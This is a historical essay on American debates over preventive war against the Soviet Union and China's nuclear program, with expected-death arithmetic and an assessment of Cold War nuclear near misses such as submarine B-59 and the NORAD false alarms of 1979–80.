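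Days after the speech, Anderson told a reporter that if he got the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. Anderson was then commandant of the Air War College, which trained senior officers. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from the post. Anderson had often made much the same argument in lectures there since 1947, and his superiors had tolerated it until he made it in public, where Moscow would hear it too.

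Many of the statements that Gentile counts as support for preventive war might describe only preemption. The Bikini board's language could mean either. The same confusion surrounds General Curtis LeMay, who headed the Strategic Air Command from 1948. According to *Winning Armageddon*, a study of his command, he favored only preemption, which meant striking first when it was clear that the enemy was about to attack. In practice the difference could be small, since a commander who expects the worst may read ambiguous preparations as an imminent attack.

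### The argument for fighting now

Most of these proposals rested on the same few claims:

- War with the Soviet Union is likely in the end.
- The American advantage is shrinking.
- A later war would be far worse than one fought now.
- An attack now would succeed and remove the danger.

Advocates put the least effort into showing that an attack would prevent a later war, although their whole case depended on it. Suppose a later war would be *k* times as destructive as a war now and has probability *q* if nobody attacks, and an attack now would prevent it with probability *s*. Attacking reduces the expected destruction only if *q* × *s* × *k* is greater than 1. If a later war would be ten times as destructive and an attack was sure to prevent it, the chance of a later war would have to exceed 10 percent. If the attack had only an even chance of preventing it, the threshold would be 20 percent.

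So the argument does not require a later war to be inevitable, although its critics often assumed it did. It does require that the later war would be much deadlier than the first, and that the first would have a good chance of preventing the later one. The formula also counts deaths in a war one starts the same as deaths in a war one fails to prevent, which many people reject.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, argued that war was unlikely. In a 1947 article that Blitz discusses, he wrote that Soviet leaders believed history would bring communism victory, so they felt no need to hurry and could retreat when they met firm resistance. Kennan also warned that a public threat could leave a government unable to back down without humiliation, even if yielding was the sensible choice. Russell's policy depended on Stalin yielding to such a threat, but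 Blitz found no sign that Russell responded to Kennan's warning.

The CIA's 1950 *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* found no firm basis for assuming that Moscow intended to expand by force if that meant war with a stronger United States. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented, for differing reasons. The CIA also warned that the Soviets might start a war if they thought a Western attack was coming. Preparing for preventive war could therefore have led the Soviets to attack first.

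Almost nobody denied that the American advantage was shrinking. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 by the end of 1955 at the latest. It cited tentative estimates that 200 bombs delivered on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. But it was hard to know how much time remained. Gordin recounts that in September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The test came in August 1949, so a government that had planned to attack at the last safe moment while it still had a monopoly would have waited too long.

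Critics also generally accepted that a later war would be worse, and hydrogen bombs soon made that true. But as believers in deterrence argue, the prospect of ruin also makes such a war less likely. An advocate of preventive war who stresses how destructive a later war would be therefore weakens his own claim that it will happen.

### What an attack could have achieved

The United States had few atomic bombs to attack with in the years when the Soviet Union could not have retaliated in kind. It had about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, according to declassified government figures. It kept none of them fully assembled.

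In 1949 a committee of six officers from the three services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, examined whether atomic bombing would defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan at the time called for attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that these attacks would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently, and could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The committee did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose its hold on the population. It thought the bombing would make most citizens more willing to fight.

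The bombing would also not seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East at first, though shortages, especially of fuel, would slow it later. Even this assessment assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because the officers had been told to leave the chances of delivery to another study. They still wanted the bomb used early in any war, since nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the findings but thought nobody could firmly estimate how the population would react.

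The committee was judging a plan to defeat the Soviet Union, whereas Anderson wanted only to destroy its nuclear plants. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) pointed out that bombing the plants would not destroy the bombs, probably between 10 and 60, that the Soviets had already made and hidden. Before August 1949 the Soviets had no bombs to hide, but American planners would still have needed to find the plants, and Gordin notes that the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union.

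Attacking the Soviet Union would also have endangered Western Europe. TIME expected Soviet troops to overrun it while the two sides exchanged atomic attacks, and thought it would be worth more to Moscow than everything American bombs could destroy in Russia. The United States might have prevented a Soviet arsenal for some years but lost the allies it wanted to protect. It would then have had to invade or keep bombing to stop the Soviets from rebuilding.

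### Why Truman's government refused

The government set out its reasons for rejecting preventive war in NSC 68, a secret review of strategy in the spring of 1950. Paul Nitze, the State Department official, led the drafting. *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about him, reports that he thought the danger of war was considerably greater than it had been the previous fall, but his team still rejected preventive war.

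NSC 68, a US policy paper from 1950, accepted that the United States could strike a powerful blow, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop it from dominating most of Europe and Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The public would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just, and such doubts would be more common in Western Europe, particularly after a Soviet occupation. Even if the United States won, it would struggle to build a stable order among nations that blamed it for the war, and would be little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

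NSC 68 recommended rearmament instead of preventive war. If the United States and its allies could build up their forces quickly enough, the shrinking advantage would be no reason to fight at once. NSC 68 still allowed for preemption, calling for the United States to strike before a Soviet blow landed, if possible.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". *Historical Trends on Preemption* ranks this moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason that the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. The documents of 1949 and 1950 cannot settle that, because there were military objections as well as moral ones, and the military objections would have given even a president with no moral qualms good reason to refuse a surprise attack.

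### The revival of 1953 and 1954

By 1953 some of the military objections had weakened. The United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons and had tested its first hydrogen device. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel that August and would soon be able to do enormous damage to American cities. To those who wanted to strike first, the American advantage was larger than in 1950 but about to disappear.

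Earlier that year, a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, had proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or face attack, according to Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. *Preempt or Prevent*, a radio commentary by Gilbert, cites Rhodes for the episode. Russell had earlier advocated the same policy, but by this time the Soviet Union could retaliate.

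In a September 1953 memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ready for instant war indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. He was thinking through a possibility and ordered no plans for it, but the memorandum shows that he took the case for preventive war seriously.

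In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately starting a war in the near future, before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real threat to American territory. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this went against every principle on which the nation was founded and that most Americans would abhor it.

Eisenhower raised another objection at a gathering of senior officers that June. He asked them to suppose that the United States had won, and to think about what it would do with a starving and ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok that had no government or communications. He doubted that such a victory would be worth having. More and bigger bombs could answer the Harmon committee's doubt that bombing would bring victory, but they strengthened Eisenhower's objection because they would cause more destruction.

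In August 1954 Eisenhower told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. His administration's basic national security policy, adopted that winter, rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

This second refusal is somewhat better evidence than Truman's that more than military weakness held the United States back. But it still does not distinguish moral restraint from fear of retaliation, because by 1954 the Soviet Union could have struck Western Europe, and perhaps a few American cities, with its own atomic bombs.

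### How seriously governments took the option

*Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that preventive war was never seriously considered. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a different conclusion in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), named for the idea that American nuclear superiority was losing its value over time. He found preventive-war thinking surprisingly widespread in the American government and argued that the changing balance influenced decisions even though no president chose to attack. By his account, American leaders felt too weak for a showdown in 1950 and 1951 and tried to keep the Korean War limited. As rearmament took effect, they became more willing to risk escalation.

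*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) also treats the question of attacking the Soviet Union as lasting from 1945 to 1955, long after the scandals over Matthews and Anderson. Gentile takes a similar view of military planning. He rejects the argument, associated with the historian Russell Weigley, that American strategy turned from winning wars to deterring them soon after 1945. Planners still meant to win, and destroying Soviet forces first fitted their assumptions. Gentile thinks Truman, in his memoirs, projected later ideas about deterrence back onto those years.

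War plans, however, are poor evidence of an intention to start a war. Perkins, citing Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod, describes the plans called Broiler and Trojan as surprise attacks. But the committee's 1949 report describes Trojan as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. The same bombers and target lists could have been used for a preventive attack, but only after a political decision that neither president made.

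The disagreement is partly about what counts as taking preventive war seriously. Influential people discussed it repeatedly for nine years, and some of them helped plan for nuclear war, but no known record shows a president ordering preparations to start one. Scott Sagan uses these episodes to argue that military officers are more inclined than civilians to favor preventive war, and that civilian control therefore makes it less likely. The Joint Chiefs' study group fits his argument, but Matthews and Russell were civilians, and the most forceful recorded objection to the group's proposal came from a general. For much of this period, no other country could have stopped an American attack or retaliated against American cities with atomic weapons, so the decision not to attack depended mainly on judgments within the American government.

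## Proposals to destroy China's nuclear program in the 1960s, and what hindsight shows

In the early 1960s American officials again considered attacking a rival, this time China, before it had the bomb. The task looked easier than before because China had only a few nuclear plants, could not strike the United States, and was quarrelling with the Soviet Union, its main protector. A raid on those plants might stop the program without the United States having to defeat China in a war.

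### Kennedy's alarm

In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate from declassified American documents. An adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its program. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later said that Kennedy used to think aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants.

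Foster told a White House meeting in June 1963 that if the Soviets helped, the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) points out that the government's published record of the meeting left this remark out.

Bundy insisted in 1988 that all this had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and historians still disagree about whether Kennedy wanted a military strike. But the Pentagon did plan for one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the secretary of defense a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, ranging from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air attack and a tactical nuclear strike. In a covering note, General Curtis LeMay called open force unrealistic because, even if China signed under pressure, there was no guarantee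 that it would keep its word. In July a Pentagon official asked the Chiefs for a plan to bomb the nuclear plants with conventional weapons. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

### Harriman's approach to Khrushchev

The Joint Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether China escalated or quickly gave in after an air strike. The diplomat Averell Harriman had already written to Kennedy that the two superpowers could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". He thought a bargain was possible because the Soviets feared a nuclear-armed Germany as much as the Americans feared a nuclear-armed China. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the multilateral force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too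 deeply involved.

When Harriman went to Moscow in July 1963 to negotiate the test ban, Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev declined to discuss either possibility. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, and that whoever lacked such weapons shouted the loudest. Waltz made much the same argument about new nuclear states in 1981.

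In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman told Washington that he had used the spread of nuclear weapons to "hammer away at China", but that Khrushchev and Gromyko had dismissed the subject. China's official news agency had meanwhile accused the Americans of wooing Moscow to keep China from the bomb, according to a July 1963 report from the N.Z. Press Association. Any sign that Khrushchev was conspiring against another communist state would have damaged his standing with communist parties everywhere. In a State Department intelligence report that September, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) judged that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb, but they were not willing to share the blame for preventing one.

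### Taiwan's offer

The Nationalist government on Taiwan, which had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, was much keener. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed that Taiwanese commandos raid the nuclear plants if the United States supplied transport and technical help. Bundy was interested but wanted the plan studied carefully. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a place as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without the Chinese shooting down the planes. He didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments agreed to set up a joint planning group, whose records are not public.

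Kennedy was assassinated that November. The CIA continued to study sabotage teams until at least early 1964.

### Robert Johnson's case against attacking

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote the first thorough civilian analysis of the question. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because American forces could devastate China and China could do nothing comparable in return, he expected its leaders to keep their weapons as a deterrent and avoid large risks.

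*An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964) examined how an attack might work. Johnson thought American bombers could destroy the known plants without using nuclear weapons. That would delay the program by "perhaps four to five years", after which the United States would have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. To gain more time, the United States would also have to destroy China's research laboratories and probably kill its scientists and engineers. Aerial photographs could not show which buildings were laboratories. They might also have missed whole plants, in which case China could test a bomb anyway and expose the attack as a failure.

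Timing was also a problem. An attack would work best before China had any weapons, but the United States would have little justification for attacking a country that had neither tested a bomb nor attacked anyone. After a test, other countries would increasingly treat China as an established nuclear power, like France. Robert Johnson expected many people to see an unprovoked attack as a racist effort to keep non-white countries weak. China might also retaliate against Taiwan, forcing the United States to abandon an ally or widen the war.

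He thought a secret raid was the most politically feasible option, but about a hundred men could at best overwhelm the guards for a while and damage key equipment. They would have to hit every plant at once, because China would reinforce any they missed. He acknowledged that destroying the plants would have one substantial benefit, since India, and perhaps Japan, would then have less reason to build a bomb.

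### The decision of September 1964

Bundy was still tempted. He scribbled a note on a memo about preventive action. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* quotes the note as "I'm for this" and treats it as support for a strike, but Burr and Richelson think he may only have been asking for more analysis.

On 15 September 1964 Bundy met Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the director of the CIA. They preferred a Chinese test to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking the plants only if fighting with China broke out for some other reason, but were still willing to ask Moscow about joint action. President Lyndon Johnson approved their position the same day. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either superpower.

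The president was campaigning as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Nobody knows how much Robert Johnson's work influenced him. In the spring, Rusk had sent the president a short summary that advised against attacking except possibly as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October. Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack before China could deliver nuclear weapons, and the Americans refused. In December George Rathjens, an official at Foster's agency, reconsidered the case for a strike while writing for a presidential committee on the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to how a strike would discourage other countries from seeking the bomb. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, say that the committee's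 chairman was interested in rolling back the Chinese program but other members were opposed.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

On 2 March 1969, more than four years after China became a nuclear power, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 men. A larger battle followed there on 15 March. In August, fighting spread to the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

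On 18 August 1969 Boris Davydov, a junior diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with a State Department official and asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. He suggested that this would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades. Six years earlier, during Harriman's trip to Moscow, the United States had sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear program.

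President Nixon had told his advisers four days earlier that it would be against American interests for the Soviet Union to smash China. In early September a senior State Department official, Elliot Richardson, said publicly that the United States would not exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a major war. But Patrick Tyler, in a history cited by Burr and Richelson, argues that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

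The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended to attack. If the threat was a bluff to bring China to the table, it apparently worked. If it was serious, Moscow may have held back because of American disapproval, fear that a few of China's several dozen warheads would survive, or the prospect of a long land war. Only the last two would mean that China itself deterred the attack, so the episode is uncertain evidence that a small arsenal deters a superpower.

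### What China did with its weapons

*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) collects many forecasts that officials made in the early 1960s, which can be compared with what followed. Analysts at the State Department and at RAND, a research organization working for the Air Force, expected a nuclear China to be cautious. A Pentagon office expected China to be able to destroy San Francisco, Chicago, New York and Washington by 1975. It thought that by 1980 Americans would have to reckon with "a possible 100 million U.S. deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened.

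China did not test an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980, and it kept fewer than 300 warheads until about 2019. On the day of its first nuclear test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has never used one. In 1965 US Navy officials, including Paul Nitze, proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage because they feared it might attack the United States and make the Soviet Union look responsible. China did not launch a missile from a submarine, even in a test, until the 1980s.

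The analysts who predicted that a nuclear-armed China would be cautious were closer to the truth, although its ambush of Soviet soldiers in 1969 was reckless. China also invaded Vietnam in 1979 but did not use nuclear weapons.

The pessimists were more accurate about the spread of the bomb. India tested a device in 1974, partly because of China, and Pakistan followed India, though Japan has never built a bomb. Burr notes in *The United States, China, and the Bomb* that apparently nobody in the 1960s foresaw that China would supply nuclear weapons technology, but it later helped Pakistan build its bomb. The Chinese program also gave Washington a reason to want a nonproliferation treaty. Rusk said in late 1963 that American interest in one was 95 percent because of China.

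An attack might also have deprived the United States of a useful partner. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department analyst, argued in October 1963 that a modest Chinese force could threaten the Soviet Union without threatening the United States, and that Washington should keep the two communist powers divided. Bundy had warned Chiang Ching-kuo that attacking the mainland could drive China back toward Moscow. Nixon later built his policy on the division between China and the Soviet Union.

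The optimists' case looks weaker if the comparison extends to the present. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020 and built hundreds of new missile silos. It can now do what the Pentagon office expected of it by 1975. The advocates of attack were wrong by decades about when China would become this dangerous, but a war with China could still happen.

### The expected-deaths test

The arithmetic of preventive war in the previous section can be written in deaths. Let *D*(now) be the number of deaths an attack would be expected to cause, *D*(later) the number in the later war it is meant to prevent, and *P* the chance of that war if nobody attacks. Let *s* be the share of the later danger that the attack removes. Attacking saves lives on average only if:

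*D*(now) < *s* × *P* × *D*(later)

Suppose that war now would kill 10 million people, a later war would kill 500 million, and attacking would remove a fifth of the danger. Attacking would then prevent an expected 100 million times *P* deaths, where *P* is the chance of the later war without an attack. This exceeds the 10 million killed now only if *P* is above 10 percent. With the same death tolls, that threshold changes greatly with *s*, the share of the danger that attacking removes.

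| Share of the later danger removed (*s*) | Chance of a later war needed to justify attacking |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 2 percent |
| 0.5 | More than 4 percent |
| 0.2 | More than 10 percent |
| 0.05 | More than 40 percent |
| 0.02 or less | No chance is high enough |

Robert Johnson expected an attack to delay China's program by four to five years, whereas advocates of preventive war tend to assume that *s* is close to 1, which would mean that China never rebuilt. If the danger was spread evenly over a century, a five-year delay would remove only about a twentieth of it. The United States could try to remove the rest by attacking every five years, but twenty wars at 10 million deaths each would kill 200 million people, and the chance of the later war would still have to exceed 40 percent to justify them. Johnson also expected each attack to be harder than the last. Conquering China might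 have ended the program for good, but with far greater losses. If an attack made China angrier and more determined to arm, *s* could be negative.

A small raid fares better under the formula. If bombing two plants killed few people directly but carried a 2 percent chance of starting a war that killed 10 million, *D*(now) would be about 200,000. Even if the raid removed only a twentieth of the danger, it would pass the test if the chance of a later war killing 100 million people, the Pentagon office's figure for American deaths, was above 4 percent. A reasonable official could have believed in 1964 that the chance was that high. But if the raid had a 20 percent chance of starting the war, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. The case for a raid therefore depended on guesses about both escalation and rebuilding.

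The formula also ignores who dies. The first victims would have been workers at the Chinese plants and the Taiwanese raiders, whose usual missions, Robert Johnson wrote, offered almost no chance of survival. Retaliation would most likely have fallen on people on Taiwan. Any lives saved would have been those of unknown people decades later, many of them in the United States, whose government was making the estimates. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill people who have not attacked anyone will reject the raid even if it passes the test. Accepting the trade still requires trusting a guess at *P*, and officials in the same government disagreed sharply about how dangerous China would be.

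### What the peaceful outcome proves

Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". The absence of nuclear war with China since 1964 does not by itself justify that much confidence. Suppose one official in 1964 put the chance of such a war over the next sixty years at 20 percent and another put it at 1 percent. Both would have expected peace, with 80 and 99 percent confidence, so an observer who began by finding them equally credible should now favor the second by only about 55 to 45. Restraint could have been the wrong decision and still have been followed by peace. Nobody can observe what would have followed an attack, either.

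Historians can better judge whether an attack would have worked, because they can compare what American planners believed with what China was doing. In July 1963 the American intelligence agencies admitted in a joint estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, that they still had substantial gaps in their knowledge. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou, which made Baotou the most likely target. Baotou had no such reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that Robert Johnson's study of April 1964 described as incomplete. In fact, Lanzhou had been producing weapons-grade uranium since January, and by April workers at another site, Jiuquan, had made the first nuclear components for the bomb. A raid on Baotou would not have stopped the October test, and by the time Johnson's study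 reached the White House, bombing Lanzhou as well might not have stopped it either.

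## How close the near misses came to nuclear war

How close an incident came to nuclear war depends on what people would have done next, so documents help less here than with whether a raid on China would have stopped its first bomb, which they can largely settle. Three surveys cover many of the same incidents and disagree about them. Chatham House examined 13 cases in 2014 and concluded that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people had thought. Tertrais found in 2017 that none of his 49 episodes had come truly close. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents but does not grade them, because experts disagree about how to interpret the history.

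### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys chose their cases differently. Chatham House looked for cases in which misjudgment or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, so it left out accidents with weapons. It also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because it judged that both sides had escalated deliberately. Yet Berlin is one of the few crises in which a president looked at a plan for a nuclear first strike. Baum and colleagues record that American officials drew up an attack on 1,077 targets. Instead of ordering the attack, Kennedy had a Pentagon official give a speech revealing how far ahead the American arsenal was.

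Baum and his coauthors wanted examples of 14 different ways a nuclear war could start, so their 60 incidents include some remote ones and are not a count of narrow escapes. The list includes the Second World War itself, President Trump's threats against North Korea in 2017, and an attempt by the Islamic State to obtain "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist.

The surveys also differ over what "close" means. Chatham House treats an officer's decision that an alarm is false as a narrow escape, while Tertrais treats it as careful management, and both descriptions can be true of the same incident. The meaning of "crisis" is also disputed. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars treat nuclear crises as events with a common logic but disagree about what that logic is.

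### A test for closeness

Putting the same four questions to every incident makes the cases easier to compare:

- Did the alarm or provocation reach someone able to fire a nuclear weapon?
- How many independent barriers still stood in the way?
- Did anyone seriously consider firing?
- How good is the testimony?

An incident counts here as coming close to nuclear war if someone able to fire seriously considered it and no more than two independent barriers remained. A barrier is independent if it would still have worked after the others failed. Examples are a second officer whose consent the captain needs and a radar that does not share the faulty computer. The cutoff of two is arbitrary, but most of the grades depend on whether anyone considered firing.

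When the evidence for a near miss is testimony, we need to ask whether the event happened as well as how close it came to nuclear war. John Bordne, who served with an American missile unit on Okinawa, said that in October 1962 his crew received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles. By his account, the crew became suspicious because nobody had raised the alert to its highest level, and headquarters withdrew the order when they asked about it. If this happened, it was among the closest calls on record, but Baum and colleagues note that others dispute the story and that there may have been no such order.

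### Submarine B-59

Hellman (2022) judges in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that no other Cold War incident was as dangerous as the missile crisis, and says every expert he has asked agrees. Some of Kennedy's advisers were less worried at the time. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later said they had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. But no one in Washington knew then that the Soviet submarines near Cuba had nuclear torpedoes.

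Four submarines had left the Kola Bay in northern Russia on 1 October. Chatham House says each carried three nuclear torpedoes, but a Soviet planning report from that September, published by the National Security Archive (2022), provides for only one each. On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but Chatham House found that nobody had told the submarine commanders.

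The best-known version of what followed dates from a 2002 conference in Havana. In that version, the vote was two to one, and only Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused to fire. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said at the conference that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave a less dramatic account in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C and men were fainting in the bad air. After about four hours of this, something stronger than the earlier charges exploded near the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to assemble it for battle, shouting that war might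 already have started. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface, though Orlov does not mention a vote.

According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, the danger came later, after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. In a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive summarizes, he said that Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night and met searchlights, low-flying aircraft and gunfire. Thinking that war had begun, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

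As far as historians know, Arkhipov spoke about the episode in public only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. He was then the only living witness to the events on the tower. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described an aircraft that turned on its searchlights a second or more before it opened fire. If the captain, Savitsky, had dived at the first shots, he said, nobody below would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or past it. But the light blinded Savitsky, so he could not give any orders. By the time he could see again, the plane was clearly aiming to miss.

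Arkhipov said nothing about a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. His silence is weak evidence that there was no order, because he was angry that a newspaper had published the story in 1995, which he saw as an attack on the Soviet navy. The submarine commanders had also kept the matter out of the report they drafted in December 1962. But Arkhipov's claim that the captain could not give orders conflicts with Ketov's version. Baum and colleagues cite an interview in which the submarine's communications officer credited Arkhipov with calming the captain, but said the crew had never been close to firing on purpose.

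On another of the submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered a torpedo readied mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance. Even an order like this does not prove that a captain meant to use the torpedo.

The B-59 incident still passes the test. The danger reached the submarine's captain, Savitsky, who had a nuclear weapon on board and no contact with his superiors. He probably considered using it, since Orlov, Ketov and two of B-59's other officers all say that he called for the torpedo, though none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Evidence published since 2002 has strengthened the claim that he called for it, but has also cast doubt on the story that the officers voted. According to Chatham House, three senior officers on B-59 had to agree to a launch, so two others could still have prevented it. Sources conflict on whether the crew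 also needed an order from Moscow. Firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships would have been nuclear war, though not necessarily a full-scale one.

### Two spy planes and the weapons in Cuba

On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had flown toward the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test, and the northern lights prevented him from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles before they ran short of fuel. The Alaskan air command sent two fighters to escort him home. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of conventional ones. Only the president could authorize their use, but each pilot, alone in his cockpit, could fire them by pushing a few buttons.

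Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy afterward that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, which "might push us to a fateful step". Chatham House draws on his letter and on detailed histories of the flight, so the evidence is good. Two men were able to fire nuclear weapons during the incident, with only their own discipline to stop them. But the incident fails the test because there is no sign that either of them, or anyone on the Soviet side, considered a nuclear launch.

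Also on 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but he chose not to. The bombing would have been a conventional strike, still several steps short of nuclear war.

One of those steps was an invasion. Hellman stresses that it could have met battlefield nuclear weapons that its supporters knew nothing about. On 27 October British military chiefs heard that the Americans planned to invade in two days. Nobody is on record as having prepared to fire these weapons, so they do not pass the test either. But the test measures how near anyone came to firing, so it understates a danger that would have arisen only if Kennedy had chosen to invade, which he was still considering.

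The crisis also produced false alarms that ended quickly. On 25 October a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised an alarm. This set off the wrong siren at an air base in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. When nothing exploded, they found that a satellite had appeared while someone was running a test tape of an attack. Baum and colleagues list both cases, and no one considered firing in either.

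### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert and that the emergency command plane took off. NORAD checked separate radars, which showed no missiles, and established that the alarm was false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to ask what kind of system could allow such incidents.

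The following March, the Soviet Union set off an alarm by launching four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, reported that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held an emergency conference call and then ended it.

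On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of a Soviet attack. In the best-known account, Odom called the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in the middle of the night to say that 220 missiles were on their way, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski was within a minute of calling the president when Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected anything.

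Chatham House and Kimball date these calls to June 1980, but Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) dates them to November 1979. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later a CIA director, who was repeating what Brzezinski had told him. In Gates's version, the first figure was 250. Odom's papers give some support to the June date, since he wrote that he had listened to the conference call that night and found it "eerie".

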